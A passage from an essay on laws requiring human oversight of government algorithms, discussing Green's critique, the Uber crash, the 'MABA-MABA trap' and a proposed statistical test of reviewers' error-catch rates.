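Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, as experiments on automation bias and poor overrides suggest. He argues that the policies still make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because an official appears to be in control. Agencies and vendors can then blame the official when something goes wrong.

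The 2018 Uber self-driving car crash shows how blame can fall on the human supervisor, though it involved a company rather than a government. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, since she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had designed a job that required her to keep watching even though she seldom had to intervene.

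Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake in the reasoning behind such laws, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists, popular among engineers since the 1950s, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to the process because an algorithm has a weakness that people don't share. They expect to get the strengths of both, but the combination can also have the weaknesses of both, and it has problems of its own, such as automation bias and the loss of skills.

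Crootof and colleagues argue that the law should regulate the whole system, and they don't conclude that the person should be removed from it. They disagree among themselves about how much to trust people and algorithms. Under their proposal, a regulator would state what the person is there to do, then check that the software, working conditions and organization make it possible. They cite the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, and the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

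Lawmakers still have good reason to keep a duty like the one in Article 14, because without it some organizations would save the money and leave nobody with the authority to correct faults like the one in Allegheny County. Green's evidence shows that oversight often fails, but much of it concerns people who had little information, time or feedback. Better conditions might improve their performance, and a law can require those conditions.

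A legal duty to make human review effective would be more useful if it required a test. Suppose a machine makes 20 dangerous errors per 10,000 cases and a regulator allows ten. The deployer must show that its reviewers catch at least 50% of the errors. If they catch 55 of 100 realistic planted errors, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 45% to 64%, so the deployer has not shown that the rate is at least 50%. It would need more evidence, better reviewers or a better machine.

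Deployers could inflate their scores on such a test by planting easy errors, so an independent body would have to choose the errors. Small organizations may also have too few cases to produce a usable estimate, and might need to pool their results. A good score would not answer one of Green's objections. If a government should not predict which of its citizens will commit fraud, it should not do so even when its reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors.
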